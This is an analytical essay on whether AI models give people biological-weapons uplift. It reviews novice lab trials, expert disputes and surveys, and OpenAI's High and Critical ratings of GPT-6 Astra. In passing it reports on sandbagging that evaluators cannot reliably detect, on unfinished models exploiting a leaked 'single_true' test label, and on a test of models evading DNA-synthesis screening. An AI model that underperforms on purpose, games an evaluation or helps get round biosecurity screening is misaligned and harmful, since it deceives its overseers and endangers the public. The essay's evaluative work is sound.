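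The 41% figure probably overestimates how well the others would have done with correct advice, because people who chose correctly despite unreliable help may also have been more careful or more capable in the laboratory. Still, the new analysis suggests that poor laboratory technique alone does not explain the low success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models had done much worse with badly written questions. Both findings suggest that a new trial could show a larger benefit, but they don't show how large, because no novice in the 2025 trial used the newer models' advice.

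### Why the trials give different answers

| Trial | People | Models | Outcome | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
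| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | One basic laboratory task | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |

The age of the models explains some of the variation. GPT-4 was much weaker than the models of 2025, and OpenAI's trial gave it no browsing or other tools. But age can't explain the contrast between the computer tasks and the large laboratory trial, because participants in both used many of the same models.

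Scoring also explains some of the difference between results on question sets and results in the laboratory trial. Every correct answer on a question set adds to the score, but the trial counted a person who completed two core tasks and nearly finished the third as a failure, the same as someone who never began. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what matters for an attack, since an unfinished weapon does no harm, but detecting a change in the success rate takes far more participants.

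Mistakes also waste more time in a laboratory. Someone answering a question can discard a bad suggestion in a minute, whereas someone growing cells may lose several days before noticing that the advice was wrong. A correct answer completes a computer task, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry it out.

None of these trials covers everything someone would have to do to cause harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The written plans cover more stages, but nobody tried to carry them out. One can't simply multiply the results together, because a novice who writes a good plan may be better or worse than average at laboratory work.

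### OpenAI's laboratory studies and the age of the evidence

OpenAI was developing a hands-on test of novices by September 2024, when it released its o1-preview model. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless substitute tasks, and that it had worked with Los Alamos on the use of AI in laboratories. The system card for GPT-6 Astra lists "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among the evidence for the High rating but doesn't name the studies or give their results, so readers can't tell whether they support the rating.

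The published laboratory trials tested much older models than the ones now on sale. When the Active Site trial began, participants had OpenAI's o3, which the company placed below High. GPT-5, the first model in the trial that OpenAI treated as High, became available on August 7, 2025, when about two of the eight weeks remained. For most of the trial, participants used OpenAI models that the company did not expect to give novices meaningful help.

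This makes the trial a poor test of whether Astra deserves its rating. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst a frontier model could do. The result fits OpenAI's judgement of o3 reasonably well, but the interval is too wide to confirm it.

The delay has more to do with how long trials take than with what they cost. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. Researchers can give a finished set of questions to each new model within days, but a trial needs new participants every time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

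METR expects later trials to go faster without becoming less rigorous, because researchers now know much more about how to run them. The Active Site results came out almost eight months after the first session. If a trial of Astra had started on the model's release date, September 3, 2026, and followed the same timetable, its results would appear in late April 2027.

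## Why experts disagree about how much novices gain

Nobody has published a trial of novices working with Astra, so experts have to judge the danger from partial evidence, and their conclusions vary widely. The argument for concern has four steps:

1. More people want to cause mass harm with biology than are able to.
2. Lack of expertise stops many of them.
3. AI models supply expertise.
4. The number of people able to cause such harm therefore rises.

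Experts dispute every step, but they argue most about whether expertise is the main obstacle and whether a chatbot can provide it.

### How many people would try?

Biological terrorism has been very rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack, and that people who want to kill use easier weapons.

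The reply is that the scarcity of past attacks could mean either that few people wanted to start an epidemic or that people wanted to but gave up because they didn't know how. Righetti guesses that among science graduates who could make a dangerous virus, about three in a hundred million would try in a given year. A rate that low matters only if the number of able people becomes very large, which is what proponents of the argument predict. Righetti also lists the rate at which people become willing to attack among the estimates with the weakest evidence.

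Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found five cases of people using Claude for worrying biological research and had banned the accounts. One case may have involved a state or military research group, according to Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users in all five cases as scientists. The cases are therefore better evidence about help to trained people than about help to novices, although a company can report only the misuse it notices.

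### What an attacker needs besides expertise

In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It added that information causes no harm until someone has physically made and released something. The comparison with the internet is now less convincing, since novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were about four times as accurate on computer tasks when they used AI. The point about physical work still holds, because an attacker needs materials, equipment, a workspace and a lot of time, and has to avoid attracting attention.

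In 2025, OpenAI described these physical barriers as real but "not absolute". It didn't estimate how much protection they give, but it said that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. Its policy therefore doesn't depend on the barriers being weak.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of dangerous knowledge, gives three reasons to worry about knowledge even if materials and equipment are the main obstacles today. First, automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make equipment easier to use. Second, some knowledge helps people overcome those obstacles. Third, someone who knows about a more dangerous threat could do more damage if an attack succeeded. The first reason is a prediction, and its strength depends on how quickly those services spread and how carefully their providers screen customers.

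Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that most assessments stop too early, because making a biological agent is only the beginning of making a weapon. Each later stage requires different skills, and someone has to keep all the stages working together, often in secret. The American and Soviet programmes had state money and professional staff, yet both had agents that failed partway through.

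This history is a good reason to doubt that one person with a chatbot could reproduce a state weapons programme. It is less reassuring about the scenario Righetti studied, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic, because that wouldn't require industrial production on a state's scale.

### Can a model teach practical skill?

Some of the disagreement about tacit knowledge comes from people using the term for different things. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) follows the sociologist Harry Collins in distinguishing three kinds:

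- Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words, but usually nobody has done so.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a practised feel for an instrument.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that works together, and no single member has all of it.

A language model could plausibly supply weak tacit knowledge, because it can be written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the other kinds matter too. In one Soviet case, a factory received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but its staff still couldn't produce it. They needed the designers to come and work beside them, and then years of testing to adapt the process to the site, so production took five years.

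Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that novices can't judge the advice they get from a model. Joe Torres, who co-authored the Active Site trial, said in *Bio hazards* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with biosecurity experts, that laboratory biology is more like an apprenticeship than a body of facts. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts. Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and its own scientists, which tried to spread a biological agent from a rooftop but harmed nobody. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay slightly exaggerated how delicate the work is, and that the cult was unusually incompetent. The example also partly supports the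 argument for concern, since a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, argues that experts have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian extremist who completed difficult chemical work to build a bomb, and conclude that a model can put into words most of what such a project requires. They also held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance on recovering a live virus to be accurate.

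Brent and McKelvey conclude that those models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, and their example of making an explosive doesn't involve keeping cells alive for weeks. OpenAI, which had reasons to be cautious, placed even its later o3 model below High.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more careful case. They and their colleagues at SecureBio divide laboratory skill by how long it takes to learn:

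| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree with the sceptics that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which many students learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. But most students have teachers and equipment that someone else maintains, so the number of graduates doesn't show how quickly a person could learn alone and in secret.

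The Active Site trial has evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI kept their cells alive, which suggests that people can learn some basic skills in weeks, but very few in either group finished the core tasks. In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues attributed some of the failures to wrong advice, which better models can fix. The title of Jia and colleagues' post goes too far if it means that practical skill is no barrier at all.

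Experts still disagree mainly about whether a dangerous outcome requires expert judgement or only basic skill. Outsiders can't settle this, because a convincing answer would have to describe the easiest route in detail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and that the danger of these weapons often rules out testing.

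The two sides also sometimes have different people in mind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told *Bio hazards* that she is particularly concerned about people with some expertise. OpenAI's definition of a novice includes many of these people, so evidence that a model can't help someone with no science background wouldn't show that the model is below High.

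### Does removing one obstacle raise the risk?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that even if a model gives novices useful expertise, the danger may hardly change, because the chance of completing an attack is "bounded by its most binding stage". If only 2% of people could get through the hardest stage, no more than 2% could complete the attack, however much help they had with the other stages.

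But a limit of 2% still leaves room for a large increase. If 10% of people pass the first stage of a project, 2% pass the second, and success at one is independent of success at the other, then 0.2% pass both. A model that raises the success rate at the first stage to 50% raises the overall rate to 1%, five times as high, without making the second stage any easier.

The increase disappears if the few people who can pass the second stage could already pass the first. Then 2% succeed with or without the model, because everyone it helps through the first stage fails at the second. Real attackers are probably somewhere between these cases, since a careful and determined person is likely to do better at both stages. Studies that test one stage at a time can't show how close they are to either one.

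### Small probabilities and very large harms

The case for precaution depends on multiplying a small probability of an attack by a very large harm. Righetti gives the example of an extra 0.5% annual chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people. That comes to 1,500 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year there would be no such outbreak and no deaths from one.

Righetti's model starts with the number of people who have relevant training and some money, then estimates how many could make a known virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. The model assumes no new safeguards.

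| | Baseline (90% range) | With AI help (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of people who could do it rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the additional people are less likely to try than the biologists who already could. Righetti also assumes that the share of science graduates who try would double if success became easier. In the model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but if one in a million able graduates also tried each year, the figure would exceed 100,000.

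The Active Site results suggest that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to produce a gain as large as the one in Righetti's scenario, although that trial used a shorter set of tasks. But Righetti, a co-author of the trial, told *Bio hazards* that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded.

It is hard to check whether these forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. If the true annual chance of an epidemic is 0.1%, the probability of a decade without one is 99%, and if the chance is 1%, the probability is still 90%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be very weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

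The estimate of harm also depends heavily on rare, extreme epidemics. Most of Righetti's sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out those with more than 100 million deaths lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Someone could make almost any precaution look worthwhile by assuming a bad enough worst case. I would trust the model's list of important factors more than its final number.

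Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their combined estimate of the annual risk was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with AI help. Reading Righetti's reasoning first may have pulled their answers towards the original estimates, but some of their individual ranges still didn't overlap.

### What surveys of experts have found

Two larger surveys asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Parry and colleagues put a similar question, which also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, to the 77 people who forecast the Active Site results. They surveyed 65 of the 77 again once the results were known.

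| Survey | Assumption | Median chance in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | None, before the trial results | 0.3% |
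| | None, after the trial results | 0.2% |
| | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Most participants in the first survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the first group's answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, yet the people Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still said 0.3%. These were different people, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But it suggests either that a test score seems less alarming once a model has achieved it, or that the first group had expected a model with that score to have more practical ability.

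Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the initial survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After seeing the trial results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The range narrowed considerably, though people had also seen each other's forecasts by then.

The 17 virologists made the least accurate predictions of the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would finish without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters also guessed too high, at 8% and 16%. The virologists' larger error could be chance, since there were so few of them, but it fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that skilled people often don't realise how much they know. It is also a reason for caution when experts say a laboratory task is easy.

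Surveys have other weaknesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, warns that people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people know both biology and AI well enough to give meaningful estimates.

### Who holds which view, and what they stand to gain

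SecureBio and the two RAND researchers think practical skill is a weaker barrier than many people assume, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera think most assessments underrate this barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, also stresses that making a virus takes much more than having its genetic material. Righetti takes the risk seriously but recommends targeted safeguards that preserve the benefits for science.

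Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate a model's risks. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Jetelina asked whether recent warnings about AI in general were partly hype before a share sale, and concluded that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". A High rating, on the other hand, costs OpenAI money and frustrates some of its customers.

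Demand for SecureBio's tests depends partly on AI companies worrying about biological risks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has spent years studying the human side of weapons programmes, and favours export controls and treaty inspections over early regulation of new technology. Biologists who use the models bear much of the burden of restrictions. These interests are relevant, but they don't show whose account of laboratory work is correct.

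### Results that would separate the two sides

Researchers can't settle this disagreement by asking novices to make a weapon, because that would be dangerous and would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But they can run harmless experiments for which the two sides should predict different results.

The most obvious test is a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models, which the team planned for late 2026. People who think bad advice held novices back should expect many more of them to finish. Sceptics should expect the models to give better answers but novices to do little better in the lab. After seeing the first results, forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. A trial of the same size couldn't distinguish that from no effect, but it could easily detect a rise to 25%, or about 19 finishers out of 77.

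Researchers could also give a third group correct instructions written by experts. If those novices failed as often as the others, better advice from a model would be unlikely to help much. If most of them succeeded, a model's usefulness would depend mainly on whether it could give equally good advice.

Moving novices to a different laboratory would test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that written procedures don't transfer well. Novices who had learned a task in one laboratory would repeat it in another, with different equipment and only a model to help them adapt. Jia and colleagues estimate that this kind of adaptation takes months to years without AI, so quick success would be evidence that models can replace some of the experience it normally requires.

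Finally, a trial could have novices complete one continuous project, in which a mistake in the first week can ruin the work of the sixth. Sceptics who emphasise integration should expect far fewer novices to finish than results on the separate tasks would suggest. Olvera's interviewees said that even the most sceptical among them would change their minds if general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could do the work that novices now do by hand.

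## Why the same model is judged not to be Critical

GPT-6 Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology but none of the four for the Critical level. OpenAI's case for rating the model High rather than Critical rests mainly on those four failures.

To be Critical, a model has to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI thinks that creative ideation and the design of new pathogens are two important obstacles to this. Asking a model to design a pathogen would be an irresponsible test, so OpenAI uses harmless prediction tasks that require some of the same understanding. It gave Astra these tasks, using a helpful-only version where refusals might have hidden the model's capabilities. Astra fell short of every threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical"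 but should keep its High safeguards.

Each step in this argument could fail separately. A model might help an expert without being good at design, design well without predicting well, or predict better than its test scores suggest.

### Four prediction tasks

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's best score | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viral-vector packaging | Rank altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy by how well they package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
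| Protein function | Predict how single changes to a human protein affect the way it works | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell-entry ranking | Rank pairings of viral and animal proteins by how readily the virus gets into a cell | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Co-evolution | Predict which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA evolve together | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

OpenAI already used the packaging test for earlier models. The other three are new and use unpublished laboratory results, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The experiments posed little danger. In the cell-entry experiments, for instance, the viruses couldn't reproduce and the researchers introduced no new mutations.

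In the packaging test, the model gets 5,000 examples with known results and has to rank 1,100 others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the real order. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, so Astra got about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. But it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. Astra improved on Sol's score of 0.30 in the protein-function test, but only barely on Sol's 0.43 in the cell-entry test.

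The co-evolution score is harder to interpret. Before each stage of a 30-day experiment, the model assigns a probability to every mutation that could appear next. The lower the probabilities it gave to the mutations that did appear, the higher and worse its score. If OpenAI averaged the natural logarithms of those probabilities, which is the usual method, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000 for each mutation that appeared, and Astra's 12.58 to about 1 in 290,000. To reach the threshold, Astra would have had to give those mutations probabilities typically about 24 times as high.

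In October 2026, OpenAI ran the same four tests on GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life-science research. This was a sensible choice because design ability might well appear first in a model built for biologists. In November, OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High. In the new system card, results on the High tests declined slightly, but Mowshowitz saw "net small progress" on the Critical tests.

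### Where the thresholds come from

On most of the High tests, scientists answered the same questions as the model, and OpenAI set the threshold from their scores. It has no such comparison at the Critical level. OpenAI chose the threshold for the packaging test with guidance from its own staff and outside experts. For the other three tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts, and for co-evolution it also built a statistical baseline from the mutations seen in other runs of the experiment. It calls all four Critical thresholds preliminary.

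A survey of 14 people can give a reasonable first guess, but OpenAI has published only the resulting numbers, so readers can't tell whether the experts roughly agreed. Such a survey would also be hard to answer well, because nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 on the protein-function test could help an expert create a new threat, or that a model scoring 0.50 couldn't.

Astra would pass the packaging test if the threshold were 12% lower. The protein-function threshold would have to fall by a third and the cell-entry threshold by 40% for it to pass those tests. An ordinary disagreement among experts about where to set the thresholds could therefore reverse the packaging result, but probably not the other two.

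Even then, it isn't clear what would follow, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four tests a model must pass to count as Critical. Three passes out of four were enough for High. Astra was fairly close to Critical if one pass is enough, but a long way off if a model needs three.

OpenAI had begun replacing its older Critical tests before it started testing Astra, so it is unlikely to have chosen the new tests because Astra did badly on them. The company expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. That is reasonable for tests this new, but a future model could then get a different rating for reasons that have little to do with its biological capability.

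### Was the model tested at full strength?

OpenAI has trained its models to refuse requests in many of the areas that matter for the Critical level. It therefore reported results from a helpful-only version of Astra on the three new tests and used whichever version did best. The helpful-only version scored higher on cell entry and co-evolution. On protein function it did slightly worse than the ordinary version, 0.35 against 0.40, so refusals don't seem to explain why Astra missed that threshold.

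This is a better procedure than the one OpenAI used at the High level, where 16 refusals left the result of one test in doubt. But a model that no longer refuses may still perform below its full ability, so even these scores are only a lower bound.

The packaging test had such a limit. Astra could search the web and write programs, but the programs ran on ordinary processors. Researchers usually train this kind of prediction tool on graphics chips, which are much faster. A well-funded expert would have graphics chips, so the test may understate what that expert could do with the model.

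The scores also depend on the model having tried, and OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch one that deliberately did badly.

The two tests that OpenAI has now retired show how a score can mislead for more ordinary reasons. In one of them, OpenAI gave the model five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target and asked which of them did. Exactly one protein in each set attached, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some unfinished versions of the model worked it out anyway from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true".

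Revealing that there was a single right answer gave a large hint. If a model gets credit for naming the right protein, it can then score 20% by picking one at random, and the threshold was only 30%. But the leak doesn't seem to have helped the finished model. Astra scored 0%, with and without refusal training, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's score is strangely below chance, perhaps because it often named several proteins or none. If so, the 0% reflects how it answered as well as its knowledge.

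The other retired test had 550 tasks in which the model designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins. Astra's designs beat those of a free design program 11.27% of the time, far below the 90% threshold. But OpenAI scored the designs using another computer model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. A model could have raised its score by learning the mistakes in those predictions, and OpenAI expected this problem to get worse as its models improved.

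Neither problem is a reason to think that Astra is Critical, since both would tend to make scores too high. But they show that OpenAI was relying until recently on tests whose results it couldn't fully interpret. The new tests are better grounded because they compare predictions with real measurements, but there has been much less time to find their faults.

### Predicting and designing

OpenAI's best argument for using prediction tasks is that a model that fails the protein-function test should also fail to design something new. The test gives the model laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations and only requires it to predict the rest, while design is much more open-ended.

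The weakness of this argument is that a designer doesn't always need to predict well. Someone who can make and test many candidates can succeed even if most of them fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, reports, for example, that GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bound to their targets, for each of the five targets tried. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 produced 322 small proteins, 35 of which (10.9%) showed signs of binding, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026).

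Although nearly nine in ten designs failed, a laboratory can still find one that works by testing a batch, without knowing beforehand which it will be. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, a batch of ten would contain at least one success 68% of the time, and a batch of 20 would do so 90% of the time.

Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 0% at picking which of five proteins would bind. The newer result came from a later model on a different task, so the two don't contradict each other. The five candidates in the older test had all passed a standard computer check, which made them very hard to tell apart. Still, the 0% was a very poor measure of what these models could contribute to protein design.

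The protein study doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is close to Critical either. Specialist tools still handled key steps, as Faisal notes, and a protein that sticks to its target is a long way from a working drug. A pathogen is far more complicated than a small protein, and many of its properties have to work together. Testing many candidates would also be slow, conspicuous and dangerous for someone trying to make a pathogen.

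Results from ReproBAIT, a SecureBio test, raise a related doubt. The test measures how well an AI agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers describing it. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published tools' performance on six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had already said that Sol excelled at this kind of work and at protein-design workflows. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task, so at least one rebuilt tool outperformed the original.

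SecureBio also gave two versions of Astra a protein-design task with limits on time and computing power. They were the first models in its testing to produce "designable" proteins within those limits, which roughly means that a real protein should be able to fold into the intended shape.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's verdict. The tools in ReproBAIT already exist, and an expert could often obtain one or find a colleague to rebuild it. Reproducing other people's work is also different from inventing something. But a model that can build a specialised prediction tool may not need to predict well itself. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the ReproBAIT score rose by 14 points while the packaging score didn't change. OpenAI's tests may therefore miss some of the progress that an expert would find most useful.

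SecureBio's third agentic test measures whether a model can get past the checks suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. Without refusals, Astra scored 72.8%, almost the same as Sol's 72.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%. One of Astra's answers was the first to receive full marks, although SecureBio's reviewers doubted it would be practical. Because the test concerns obtaining material, it is better evidence of how useful a model would be to an attacker in general than of whether it could help create something new.

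### Help to someone who is already an expert

All four Critical tests concern design, but OpenAI also names creative ideation as an obstacle. It examined this further for GPT-6.2. According to the system card passages that Turner quotes, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would offer them dangerous ideas that weren't already public. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

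This is probably the most direct published evidence that the model isn't Critical, since the experts looked for the ability itself instead of a substitute. OpenAI hasn't released the details because they might draw attention to harmful ideas. The main limitation is that the experts used short, open-ended prompts and played someone without specialised knowledge who was looking for ideas. The Critical definition is about help to an expert, who might already have a good idea and need help with everything else.

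OpenAI's argument about obstacles has the same difficulty. A model with poor design ability couldn't create a new threat on its own, but it might still help a person who has that ability and lacks time, programming skill or knowledge of a neighbouring field. To rule out that kind of help, OpenAI would need to know what experts lack, and the four tests can't show this because no expert takes part in them. Anthropic's planning exercises, in which biologists work with the model, address this more directly, although nobody carries out the plans.

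The GPT-6.2 card describes two other exploratory tests that resemble the work of a research partner:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI grades the accuracy of each method and, separately, its novelty.

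Bio-Probe is small, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses could noticeably change the score. EUREKA-Bench may be more informative, because a model could hardly do well on it by repeating what it had read. OpenAI treats both as sources of information but does not use either to decide the Critical rating.

### The route without people

A model would also be Critical if it could make a biological threat without people, and none of the four tests covers this. A model could in principle fail all four and still run a laboratory well enough to make a known threat.

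OpenAI took a first step towards testing GPT-6.2 Astra for this ability with Sequitur Research's laboratory simulation. According to the passages Turner quotes, the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage check on its own results. OpenAI hasn't set a threshold for the test, so no score alone could have made the model Critical.

A simulation is a sensible place to start because mistakes in it hurt nobody and researchers can repeat it many times. But simulated equipment is unlikely to fail in all the ways that real equipment does, so success would show that a model can plan and manage a long project, but not that the project would work with real cells.

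Some evidence also comes from real equipment. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026) describes a campaign in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply and in larger amounts. Software from the biotechnology company Ginkgo turned the designs into instructions for laboratory robots. People mostly prepared supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines.

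The main reason not to be alarmed by the GPT-5 experiment is that the model was improving one process, with clear measurements after each round. A full engineering cycle has many different stages, and a mistake in an early one may not show until much later. The fact that people were still involved is less reassuring. Read literally, OpenAI's definition would exclude the experiment for that reason even if the product had been dangerous. But full automation is worrying because an attacker would no longer need scarce skills, and loading a machine doesn't take many.

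Current models also seem weak at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agent saw the laboratory's records up to that point and had to choose the next step. Its choice was then compared with the laboratory's own decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average (95% interval 34% to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

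The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model had passed too easily, and because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one. But a model that often picks the wrong next experiment would struggle to finish a long project by itself, so the result supports OpenAI's verdict on the automation route.

For an expert working with the model, the evidence gives less support to the judgment that it is not Critical. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed for the next one. An expert could easily supply that hint, which an unsupervised agent wouldn't get.

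### Two standards of proof

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it can't rule out that the model has reached that level. It doesn't treat Astra as Critical, although its tests can't rule that out either. Scores on substitute tasks with preliminary thresholds can make the Critical level look unlikely, but they can't rule it out, especially if the scores are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

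In OpenAI's defence, both decisions are consistent with treating a model as having reached a level when it passes most of the tests for that level. Astra passed three of the four tests for High and none for Critical. On this view, the company applied the same standard to both levels, and the decisions differ because of the test results.

But OpenAI's testing is less cautious at the Critical level than at the High level. At the High level, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises the score. At the Critical level, it uses the scores as they are, with no similar margin for error. It could have added one by, for example, setting each threshold at the lowest value any of the 14 experts proposed.

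There are good reasons to ask for more evidence before calling a model Critical. Nobody can prove that a capable model has no undiscovered dangerous ability. If that lack of proof were enough for a Critical rating, OpenAI would have to give the rating to every strong model, and it would no longer separate a model that helps students troubleshoot from one that could help start a new pandemic. Under the framework, a Critical rating may also require a halt to development, which would delay useful medical work and the model's other uses. OpenAI already applies the High safeguards to Astra, and these would prevent some of the harm if the model should have been rated Critical.

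There is a case for being as cautious about the Critical level as about High, because OpenAI expects far greater harm at the Critical level. Companies also design their High safeguards mainly with novices in mind and often relax them for vetted biologists, the kind of user the Critical definition describes. OpenAI also can't correct a mistaken classification by adding safeguards later, because its framework expects Critical safeguards to be in place while the model is still in development.

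The arithmetic behind the precautionary High rating also helps show where this disagreement lies. Suppose that needless Critical measures would impose 50 times the burden of needless High ones, and would prevent 50 times as much harm when needed. Then the same probability of being needed would justify measures at either level. To justify a higher standard of proof at Critical, OpenAI would have to show that the burden grows faster than the harm prevented. That may be true of a complete halt, but it is harder to believe of less burdensome steps, such as a larger study of experts working with the model, or closer monitoring of biologists who have special access.

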